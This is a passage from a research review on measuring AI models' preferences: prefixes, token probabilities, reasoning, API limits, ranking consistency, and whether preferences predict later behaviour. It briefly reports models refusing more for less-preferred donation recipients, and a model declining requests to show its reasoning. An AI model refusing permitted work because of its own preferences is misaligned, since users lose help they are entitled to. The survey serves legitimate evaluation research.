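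A prefix might also change the probabilities even when the model's output doesn't mention that something is wrong. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token distributions, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Five chat models each had lower entropy on their own replies than on other models' replies to the same questions. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference before post-training.

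They also tested prefixes of only a few words. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". Entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same two words followed a request to describe haggis. This held for all eight topics they tried. The two requests differed in more than how well the prefix fit them, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the base model showed the opposite pattern.

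The prefix "Haggis is" commits the model to a topic it might not have chosen, so it is closer to an argument for one option than to the neutral prefix "I prefer option (". But if an unfamiliar neutral prefix had a similar effect, it could make preferences look weaker than they are. If it multiplied all log-odds by 0.7, for example, the report's choice probability would fall from 75% to 68%, and strong preferences would also move towards indifference. The ranking of the options would stay the same, but comparisons of preference strength between studies with different prefixes would be unreliable.

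Asking the model whether it noticed the prefix can't rule out this effect. Llama 3.1 70B could often report that the researchers had started its reply, but Asvin G. and Lindsey found that this ability uses a different mechanism from the one that links surprising text to higher entropy. When they changed the model's stored representation of the question to match the prefix, the model stopped reporting the prefix as inserted. The part of the change that lay in the representations of surprise and entropy made no difference to its report.

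### A test for neutral prefixes

The comparison suggested earlier, between readings after a prefix and replies without one, could also show whether wording and style matter, if researchers repeat it with several prefixes. The question, the options and their order would stay the same across prefixes. The test needs four kinds of prefix:

1. The model's own usual opening, taken from its unprefixed replies and cut off before it names an option.
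2. Standard neutral wordings, such as "I prefer option (" and "My answer is (".
3. The same wordings in an unfamiliar style, including an extreme one. In the prefill study, Opus 4.5 disowned 93% of inserted texts in pirate dialect, but DeepSeek V3 disowned none.
4. Openings that argue for A or for B, to confirm that the test can detect a shift when there is one.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* includes ten wordings that are a useful source for the second group. Accuracy varied less across these wordings on factual questions than on moral ones. They range from "Alright, I'm going with:" to "Upon careful reflection, the response I find most appropriate is:". The second also suggests that the model has thought carefully, so its effect might come from its meaning rather than its style. Having another model reword a prefix without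 changing its meaning would help separate the two.

A few hundred pairs should be enough if the model is close to evenly split on many of them, because a prefix that lowers the log-odds of a choice by 1 reduces its probability from 50% to 27%, but only from 99% to 97%. If 100 unprefixed replies per pair all make a choice, the standard error of A's share is at most 5 percentage points.

If unfamiliar style affects the reading, the third group should differ more from the unprefixed answers than the first. If only arguments matter, the three neutral groups should agree with one another and the fourth should stand apart. A further comparison would show what kind of change a prefix causes. Let $\ell_i$ be the log-odds for pair *i* after the model's own usual opening, and $\ell_i'$ the log-odds after another prefix. The researchers can fit

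$$\ell_i' = k\,\ell_i + e_i$$

where *k* is the same for every pair and $e_i$ is what remains for pair *i*. A value of *k* below 1 with small remainders means that the prefix weakens all preferences in proportion. Large remainders mean that it changes some preferences more than others, which is more serious because it can reorder the options. Averaging the log-odds over both orders of each pair first would keep position effects out of this comparison.

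The researchers could also ask the model whether it wrote the prefix, and check whether the prefixes it says it didn't write are the ones that shift the readings. They should ask only after taking the reading, and the original prompt should not mention inserted text. When the prefill researchers warned Opus 4.5 in advance that it might not have written some of its text, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points.

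## Does the method work on models that reason first or sit behind an API?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A prefix that goes straight to the answer skips this reasoning, so the probabilities describe the choice the model would make without it, whereas users normally get the choice the model makes after reasoning. The method is also harder to use through commercial APIs, because many reject prefixes and some return no probabilities.

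In a typical reasoning model, the assistant turn starts with a marker that opens the reasoning, and a second marker closes it before the reply. Some chat templates insert the opening marker automatically. If a researcher then adds "I prefer option (", the prefix becomes part of the reasoning, and the model can still revise it before replying. To put the prefix in the reply, the researcher has to add the closing marker first. If there is nothing between the two markers, the method measures the model's preference without any reasoning beforehand.

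### Averaging over reasoning texts

The same question can lead to different reasoning on different runs. If *r* stands for a complete reasoning text, the probability of choosing A after deliberation is

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

This is the same average as before, taken over reasoning texts instead of openings. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts about the report and the poem focus on usefulness, and after these the report has a probability of 0.98. The other half focus on enjoyment, and after these it has a probability of 0.10. The average is 0.54, although the probability measured without reasoning might be 0.75.

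There are far too many possible texts to add up, but a researcher can estimate the sum from a sample:

1. Let the model reason at temperature 1 until it closes the reasoning itself.
2. Add the prefix "I prefer option (" after the closing marker.
3. Read the probabilities of A and B, and record the option mass.
4. Repeat with new reasoning texts and average the probabilities.

The last step has to average probabilities, not log-odds. In the example, averaging the log-odds would give a probability of 0.70, which isn't how often the model chooses the report. Log-odds are still the better scale for combining the two orders of a pair, once the researcher has averaged the probabilities within each order.

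Averaging choice probabilities across reasoning texts can give the wrong figure when option mass, the total probability on A and B, differs between texts. Suppose that after one text A has 0.90 and B has 0.05, while after another, where the model is about to decline, A has 0.01 and B has 0.04. The choice probabilities of A are 95% and 20%, which average to 57%. But nearly all the actual choices come after the first text. Adding up the raw probabilities before dividing gives the right figure, 0.91 out of 1.00, or 91%.

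Researchers should also publish the separate readings, because an average of 0.54 can hide very different behaviour. In the example, the model's reasoning varies, but each line of reasoning usually leads to a fairly firm choice.

### How much the readings save

Sampling reasoning texts and reading the answer probabilities after each one never has more sampling error than counting one final answer per text, provided the answers follow the same prefix, because reading the probability removes the noise of drawing the final letter. The same explanation applies to Sun and Zhang's nappy experiment, which used opening words instead of reasoning texts.

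How much the method saves depends on whether the reasoning determines the answer. The table shows how many reasoning texts each method needs for a standard error of 5 percentage points, using three invented models that all choose A 54% of the time.

| Probability of A after reasoning | Reading probabilities | Counting answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 after half the texts, 0.48 after the rest | 2 | 100 |
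| 0.98 after half the texts, 0.10 after the rest | 78 | 100 |
| 0.999 after 54% of texts, 0.001 after the rest | 99 | 100 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for long reasoning, which often ends by naming the option the model is about to choose. Reading the letter's probability takes almost no extra compute once the text exists, so it is still worth doing, but it won't much reduce the number of texts needed.

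### Cutting the reasoning short

One way to reduce the computation is to shorten the reasoning texts, which account for most of it. *Guided CoT Evaluation* (2026), by the pseudonymous developer wassname, describes a procedure for testing how a model's yes-or-no answers change when researchers remove a concept from its internal activity. The model reasons for 32 tokens. The researcher then adds "I should answer now.", the marker that ends the reasoning, and the prefix "My choice: **", and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

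This procedure uses one reasoning text, built by taking the most probable token at each step. The result is repeatable but covers only one term of the sum. For the model in the worked example, the procedure would return either 0.98 or 0.10, not 0.54. Sampling several reasoning texts would fix this.

The forced ending is harder to fix. Stopping after 32 tokens would do no harm if the model could then finish its reasoning in every possible way, but forcing an answer replaces all those continuations with whatever the model would say at that moment. In wassname's example, the model has only begun to list the parts of the request when its 32 tokens run out, so it has hardly considered the question. According to the note, the scores usually have the same sign as those without reasoning and are similar in size. Reasoning may matter little for those questions, or 32 tokens may be too few to contain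 much of it.

Ending the reasoning abruptly can also confuse the model. If "Yes" and "No" together have less than half the probability, wassname suggests doubling the reasoning to 64 tokens. The sentence "I should answer now." accompanies the closing marker because models handle the marker less well on its own. wassname also reports that the short version seems to track full evaluations well, but gives no figures.

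A researcher can check how cutting the reasoning short affects the results by taking a few dozen pairs and reading the probabilities after 32, 128 and 512 tokens, and again after the model finishes reasoning. If the probabilities stop changing at 128 tokens, the rest of the study can cut the reasoning there. Some reasoning texts may not finish within any reasonable limit. The study should report how many, because dropping them could bias the results if the model reasons longest about the pairs it rates most nearly equal, as it may well do.

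### Evidence that reasoning changes choices

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared reasoning and conversational models on choices between gambles. One question offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff would take it. The researchers gave 20 models three such pairs, framed as gains and as losses, in both orders. They sampled ten answers to each version at temperature 1, and also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States.

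For each model, the researchers calculated how closely its choices across all the versions matched those of an ideal payoff maximiser. Among the leading commercial models, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the conversational ones. It was 0.14 for the human participants. The researchers attribute this to having picked gambles where people tend not to choose by average payoff. The order of the options had almost no effect on the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

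The researchers also fitted a version of the noisy-choice formula with separate values of the reliability factor *β* for gains and losses. For the conversational version of Qwen3 30B, *β* was 56 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which amounts to choosing at random between losses. For the reasoning version, it was 726 for gains and 1,000 for losses, the highest value the fit allowed. But the formula has no term for position, so a model that always picked the first of two losses would also look random.

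These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of writing out the reasoning, because Ge and colleagues compared different models, or versions of a model with different training. They suspect that the versions diverge at an early stage of that training. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off within one model. The gambles also have an answer that reasoning can calculate, unlike a choice between a report and a poem. Reasoning might move preferences of that second kind much less, or in a different direction on each run.

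Another comparison in the study kept the model the same and asked for a letter alone, a letter with a one-sentence explanation, or a letter with a short mathematical explanation. Most models, and nearly all the conversational ones, came closer to the payoff maximiser when asked for a sentence than when asked for a letter alone. They were often further from it when asked for mathematics than when asked for a sentence. The instructions named the letter before the explanation, and the study didn't distinguish explaining before a choice from explaining after it. The request for an explanation may therefore have changed some choices before the model had written any reasoning.

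### What the providers allow

The hybrid method needs a prefix, token probabilities and a reasoning text that the researcher can read and extend. Someone running an open-weight model has all three. The large commercial services don't offer this combination for their current reasoning models.

Anthropic's newer models no longer accept answer prefixes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* states that Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if the conversation ends with a partial assistant turn, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept one. The *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* adds that Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefix only with thinking off, and that Haiku 5.5 does not accept one with thinking on or off. Anthropic lists the same error for Fable 5.1.

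Outside researchers can't repeat Sofroniew and colleagues' design on Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic retired the model on 30 November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, where it acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies when models are retired. Haiku 4.5 is still active. While Sonnet 4.5 was available, outsiders could add the bracket but couldn't read the probabilities, because Claude's interface doesn't return them. Wasson and colleagues left Claude out of their study for that reason.

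OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide doesn't describe a way to have a model continue a partial reply.

An API may not return as many alternative tokens per position as its documentation suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user got server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when requesting two or more. Another user later received 20 from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. A short trial before designing a study would catch such faults.

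For Google, xAI and DeepSeek, the best evidence is the token probabilities that Wasson and colleagues received between January and April 2026. They switched reasoning off or used non-reasoning versions throughout, because they could not extract token probabilities after a model had reasoned. The table shows how many tokens they requested, so the providers' limits may be higher. LiteLLM is a library that connects to many providers, and its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek and Mistral as accepting a prefix.

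| Model | Answer prefix | Probabilities of alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted with thinking off | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5; Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Fable 5.1 | Rejected | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None documented | None, since reasoning can't be switched off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None documented | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not tested | 20 tokens, reasoning off |
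| Grok 4.1 Fast | Not tested | 8 tokens, non-reasoning version |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Accepted by DeepSeek's interface | 5 tokens, reasoning off |
| Open-weight models run locally | Any text | Whole vocabulary, reasoning on or off |

DeepSeek is the only commercial service covered here with evidence that it supports both answer prefixes and next-token probabilities. That evidence comes from two sources, so a researcher would have to test whether a single request can use both.

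Researchers also can't read the reasoning itself on the two largest services. OpenAI and Anthropic both return it in encrypted form. Newer Claude models leave the readable thinking text empty by default and provide at most a summary. A summary can't replace the full reasoning, because the model's answer depends on the text it actually wrote.

### Working with partial access

If an API returns token probabilities but doesn't accept an answer prefix, a researcher can ask the model to reply with only an option's label and read the probabilities of the first token, taking the usual care when the API lists only the most likely tokens. This works well on models that follow the instruction. Wasson and colleagues, for example, found a high total probability on the option labels. The reading measures the choice a model makes without reasoning first.

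A researcher can also approximate the hybrid method by switching off the built-in reasoning and asking the model to discuss both options in its visible reply, then finish with a letter. The interface returns probabilities for each token the model writes, so the researcher can read those of A and B at the final letter and average them over many replies. This is Sun and Zhang's procedure with longer text before the scored position. The visible discussion may differ from the reasoning the model was trained to do in private, so the result applies only to this format.

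Haiku 4.5 accepts an answer prefix but doesn't return next-token probabilities. A researcher can still begin the reply with "I prefer option (", request a single token, and count the answers over many requests. A hundred requests cost little because each produces only one token.

Without either feature, the researcher has to sample complete replies. For a model that reasons first, the share of A's among the replies directly estimates the probability after deliberation, with no forced ending to distort it. If each reasoning text settles the answer, counting answers is also almost as precise as reading token probabilities (99 texts against 100 in the table). But the researcher still can't tell very strong preferences apart, or see whether a 54% share comes from reasoning that leads to different answers or from uncertainty that remains after the reasoning.

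Ge and colleagues used ten replies per question, which leaves a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Ten replies are enough for broad comparisons between models, but too few to tell whether one particular pair is close. Using 50 made little difference to their conclusions.

Researchers can no longer always set the temperature either. Anthropic removed the setting in the October 2026 version of its interface, so researchers have to accept the provider's sampling and can't correct for a temperature they don't know. To keep replies to the permitted labels, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, which restrict the reply to a format the developer defines. Claude Haiku 5.5 may decline requests that also ask it to write out its reasoning.

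Some of these models allow the cleaner test of whether reasoning changes a preference. Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off thinking before the reply, and GPT-6.1 Terra can run with or without reasoning. Thinking is always on in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. With the first two models, a researcher can present the same pairs in both modes and compare how often the model picks each option. With 200 replies to a question in each mode, the standard error of the difference is at most 5 percentage points, so a shift from 75% to 54% would be easy to see.

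## Do the measured choices form a stable ranking and predict behaviour?

A choice probability describes one pair of options under one prompt, but calling it a preference usually implies consistency across pairs and across forms of the same choice. Someone who prefers writing reports to writing poems, and writing poems to formatting tables, should also prefer writing reports to formatting tables, and should choose the same way when the choice comes up in another form. Researchers can test both expectations once they have measured many pairs.

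### From pairs to a ranking

Transitivity is the rule that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. If z beats x instead, the three choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them. With probabilities, researchers also have to decide what counts as beating. The mildest rule accepts any choice probability of at least one half. Writing $P_{xy}$ for the probability of choosing x over y, it is

$$P_{xy} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P_{yz} \ge \tfrac12 \quad \Rightarrow \quad P_{xz} \ge \tfrac12$$

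Many studies go further and fit a utility to each option. The Thurstone model, which dates from 1927, assumes that an option's utility fluctuates from one choice to the next around a mean *μ*, with a standard deviation *σ*. The chooser takes whichever option is higher at that moment, so

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and 0.84 at one. Its curve is close to that of the earlier noisy-choice formula, which uses log-odds.

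Suppose a model chooses the report over the poem 75% of the time and the poem over the table 70% of the time. If every *σ*² is one half, the square root is 1, and the utility gaps are 0.67 and 0.52. Setting the table's utility to 0 puts the poem at 0.52 and the report at 1.20. The model should then choose the report over the table Φ(1.20), or 88%, of the time. If the measured rate is about 88%, one scale describes all three choices.

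If the measured figure is 40%, the choices form a cycle, but fitting software still returns utilities. The next table shows the result of fitting the gaps to the readings by least squares.

| Comparison | Consistent readings | Fitted | Cyclic readings | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report over poem | 75% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Poem over table | 70% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| Report over table | 88% | 88% | 40% | 59% |

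The report ranks first and the table last in both fits. Fitting produces a ranking even if the choices don't follow one, so the useful evidence is how well the ranking predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

### Coherence and scale in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstone utilities to 23 models' choices among their 500 outcomes, using sampled answers rather than token probabilities. Their procedure selects comparisons as it goes and by default uses about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

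GPT-4o's utilities predicted which outcome it favoured in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that picked A or B at random. Across models, this accuracy rose with MMLU exam score (a correlation of 0.76). Preference cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

The researchers also offered the models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. A chooser that maximises expected utility should value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The larger models came closer to doing this, and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger.

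Beating the random chooser rules out guessing, but a model that rated how pleasant each outcome sounds would beat it too. Many pairs in such a varied list probably have an obvious winner, so 92% accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on close pairs.

### A test on token probabilities

Wasson and colleagues tested transitivity directly on first-token probabilities, without a prefix. Their stories described moral violations in seven categories: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For example, a boy setting traps for stray cats violates physical care, and an ambassador joking abroad about Americans' stupidity violates loyalty. The seven categories make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of stories, from most to least severe, and showed every pair in both orders. Each of the five models therefore produced 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities,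 for a total of 60 sets.

They checked every set against three descriptions. The first is a single ranking that each choice agrees with at least half the time. The second is a decisive ranking, which each choice must agree with at least 90% of the time. The third is a mixture, in which the model draws one of several rankings for each choice.

A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. If a model used the rankings report–poem–table, poem–table–report and table–report–poem equally often, it would choose the report over the poem, the poem over the table and the table over the report, each with probability two thirds. Conversely, a single ranking can fit choices that no mixture can produce. Suppose a model always chooses the report over the poem and the poem over the table, but splits evenly between the report and the table. No mixture can produce that even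 split, because the first two choices require every ranking in the mixture to put the report above the table.

| Model (12 sets each) | Single ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues regard this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far from random. They found that 60% of sets were free of cycles, compared with the 0.24% expected if each of the 21 choices in a set were equally likely to go either way.

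Most of the failures were also small. A set of seven options contains 35 triples and fails if even one is a cycle. The detailed results list 39 cycles in 2,100 triples, or 1.9%, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is fairly close to the rate of under 1% that *Utility Engineering* reports for its largest models, although the two studies calculate it differently. The two papers' conclusions differ more than their cycle rates do.

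### Reversing the order

The more damaging result is that the rankings often depended on the order of the options. Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two orders for each model and severity block. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of 30 cases, and in 8 of those 26 it changed whether a single ranking fitted at all. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other models for none.

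Some changes were nearly complete reversals. In the fourth block, Gemini ranked physical care worst and loyalty least bad in one order. In the other order, it ranked authority worst and physical care least bad, and its choice changed in 17 of the 21 pairs. Yet both sets of choices were perfectly transitive.

Position bias alone can produce this pattern. If a researcher arranges the seven categories in a fixed sequence and always shows the earlier one in each pair as Situation 1, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfectly transitive ranking that matches the researcher's sequence. Swapping the two situations in every pair would reverse that ranking. Gemini's results look like a weaker version of this. Transitivity within one order is therefore poor evidence of values unless the ranking stays the same after the swap.

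### What averaging can create

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of categories across blocks and orders, as many studies do from the start, and reran the tests. Four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care worst and loyalty least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 separate sets had.

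For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate rankings. Wasson and colleagues write that this is also true of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that its averaged ranking matched its ranking in one of the six severity blocks, the fourth, in both orders.

Averaging makes results look more consistent partly because it moves probabilities towards the middle. For example, readings of 0.95 in one order and 0.15 in the other average to 0.55. With three options, a mixture of rankings can fit any set of pairwise probabilities between one third and two thirds, so results in that range always pass the test. If several sets of probabilities each fit a mixture, their average does too.

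The single-ranking test has no such guarantee, and averaging can also destroy a ranking. In an example from the paper, one set of probabilities for x over y, y over z and x over z is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the ranking x, y, z. Another set is 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle where x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

The models may also have agreed about which stories were worse, without sharing a ranking of moral principles. Human raters had judged the physical-care stories more severe than the loyalty stories in every block.

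This doesn't show that averaging over orders is a mistake, because the researchers pooled two orders and six different sets of stories in one step, and their separate effects can't be recovered from the result. Averaging over the two orders can remove a position effect because the question stays the same. That justification doesn't extend to pooling different stories, since each story is a different question. A preference study could fit a ranking to each order separately, fit another to the order-averaged log-odds of the same pairs, and publish all three. If the first two disagreed substantially, readers would know that the third describes an average and may not describe any choice the model makes.

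### Better versions of the same outcome

A fixed list of options can only show whether a model's choices among those options are consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked in *Incoherent Values?* whether a preference extends to new cases. If a model chooses an outcome over some alternative, it should also choose an improved version of that outcome over the same alternative.

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. In an invented example, the versions might range from a treatment that briefly eases a disease's symptoms to one that cures it. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 of these seven-step ladders remained. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, which gives 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of the seven versions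 over one statement, and it passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed. When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures weren't due to models misjudging which version was better. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the better step 99.0% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves passed.

Coherence did not simply increase with scale. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the middle size did best both with and without reasoning:

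| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it made less difference to Opus and Nemotron and lowered GLM's score.

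Most of these results come from sampled answers. The researchers collected 20 answers per comparison at temperature zero, ten in each order. Repeated answers at that setting should be nearly identical, so the 20 probably contain little more information than two would. Most win rates were close to 0 or 1, and a curve that stays flat at either value passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvements.

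The one exception was the base version of GLM-4.5, which the researchers scored by log-probability. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, the lowest rate in the study, although they followed a rising trend about as closely as the best models' curves did. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, because continuous scores can show a tiny dip that would not appear in near-identical answers.

The choices still showed some order despite the strict failures. A simple formula based on a version's position on its ladder predicted whether a model would choose it with an AUC of 0.918 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the positions. Models generally responded to improvements, but a single step up often shifted the choice in the wrong direction. They did worst on personal freedom and religion, and best on saving lives and species.

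### One ranking or several

Most of this work treats a cycle as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model switches between several rankings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations, and comparing isotope half-lives. They sampled answers with the options in both orders, using four prompt wordings and random letters as labels.

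The first test was a stricter form of transitivity, which requires that if x beats y and y beats z, x beats z by at least the larger of the two margins. In the example with the report, the poem and the table, the report would have to beat the table at least 75% of the time. All the models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

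The strict rule holds for any single scale on which every option has the same amount of noise. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* allows the noise to differ between options, so its predicted choices can break the rule without forming a cycle. For example, if z's utility fluctuates widely, x can beat y 99% of the time and y can beat z 57% of the time while x beats z only 69% of the time. Cycles like the one with the athlete are therefore stronger evidence against a single ranking than violations of the strict rule alone.

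Chawla and colleagues' alternative is a weighted average of rankings, each with its own scores:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1 - \alpha_k}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})}} \right]$$

The weight $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ranking *k*, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made by coin flip. The fit allows up to five rankings. The effective number of rankings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$, is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

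On the runaway-car task, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The researchers also tested the formula on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, it predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the runaway-car and half-life tasks.

The population task makes it harder to interpret the extra rankings as competing values. City sizes have a correct order, but OLMo 3 7B still had an effective number of 4.86 on this task. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral task. The formula can give the same result for both, so researchers have to interpret it using what they know about the questions.

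Their result is compatible with that of Wasson and colleagues, who found that a mixture fitted only 13 of 60 sets, because the two studies set different standards. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities almost exactly. Any probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' formula produces would pass the mixture test, because each of its parts is itself a mixture of strict rankings. But a mixture can easily predict better than one ranking without matching all 21 probabilities that closely.

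### From choices to advice

Consistent choices would matter more if they predicted what models do in other tasks. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models from two unnamed providers to choose between pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a set of 72. They sampled the models' answers at temperature 1, with little or no reasoning. To reduce refusals, they began replies from one provider's models with a statement agreeing to answer, which works like an answer prefix.

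The resulting ratings agreed closely with a ranking that each model wrote out in one go (Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, and the models' advice closely followed their own preferences (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). Their advice on how to divide $100,000 followed those preferences slightly less closely (0.80 to 0.91).

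However, the donation question closely resembles the preference question. Both ask the model to choose between the same two names, so the correlations may mainly show that rewording the question doesn't change the answer. That is still useful evidence against the view that each prompt creates the model's preferences from scratch.

Refusals are a more independent test. When the researchers removed the agreeing statement, all five models needed more attempts to give a valid answer about recipients they preferred less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). So the refusals that a prefix suppresses contained information about the preferences the prefix was meant to measure.

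The quality of the models' work depended much less on their preferences. The researchers told models that a correct answer to a reading question would send prize money to a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. In the clearest positive case, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

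### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this more strongly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models over policies and over saving the lives of different animals and of people of different nationalities and religions. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

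The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts, all for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the writing model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the promise.

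The researchers used the same set-up to compare other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the text from the first condition won, excluding ties.

| First condition | Second condition | First wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
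| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome showed no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the effort instruction helped in 25. The interval in the first row is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the effect of calling the model world-class.

The other rows show that telling the models to try harder improved their work, so they had room to improve and the judges could see improvement. The models also responded to outcomes described in this way, at least when the outcomes were harmful. High-utility outcomes didn't improve the work compared with promising nothing, and larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. This counts against the explanation that the low-utility outcomes were still good ones, since both versions saved lives in three of the four categories.

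The harmful outcomes are a fairly weak control because developers train models to avoid assisting with harm. The drop in quality could therefore be a partial refusal, and it doesn't establish that a milder preference could affect the writing. Slama and colleagues suggest a related reason for their own small effects, which is that training rewards helpful work whatever cause it serves, and this may overwhelm the model's preferences. If so, a model's preferences could influence its choices but not its effort.

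*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and the ratings correlated strongly with both effort and performance. However, those ratings compare different tasks, and a model may rate a task highly because it predicts that it will do it well. Zhou and Ackerman's design is better suited to testing incentives because they kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

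### Evidence from inside the network

If a preference is more than a pattern in the answers, something in the model's internal activity should represent it and affect the choice. Researchers look for such representations with linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from the activity at one point in the network. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activity as it processes that outcome. The probe for Llama 3.2 1B predicted choices little better than chance, but the one for Llama 3.3 70B predicted them almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

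Bianco and Shiller also tested whether the activity they found has an effect. In their game of points, pain and pleasure, a probe on Gemma 2 9B separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layers onwards. That result is weak on its own, because a formula that only counted words kept much of the signal and they did not test the probes on new prompts.

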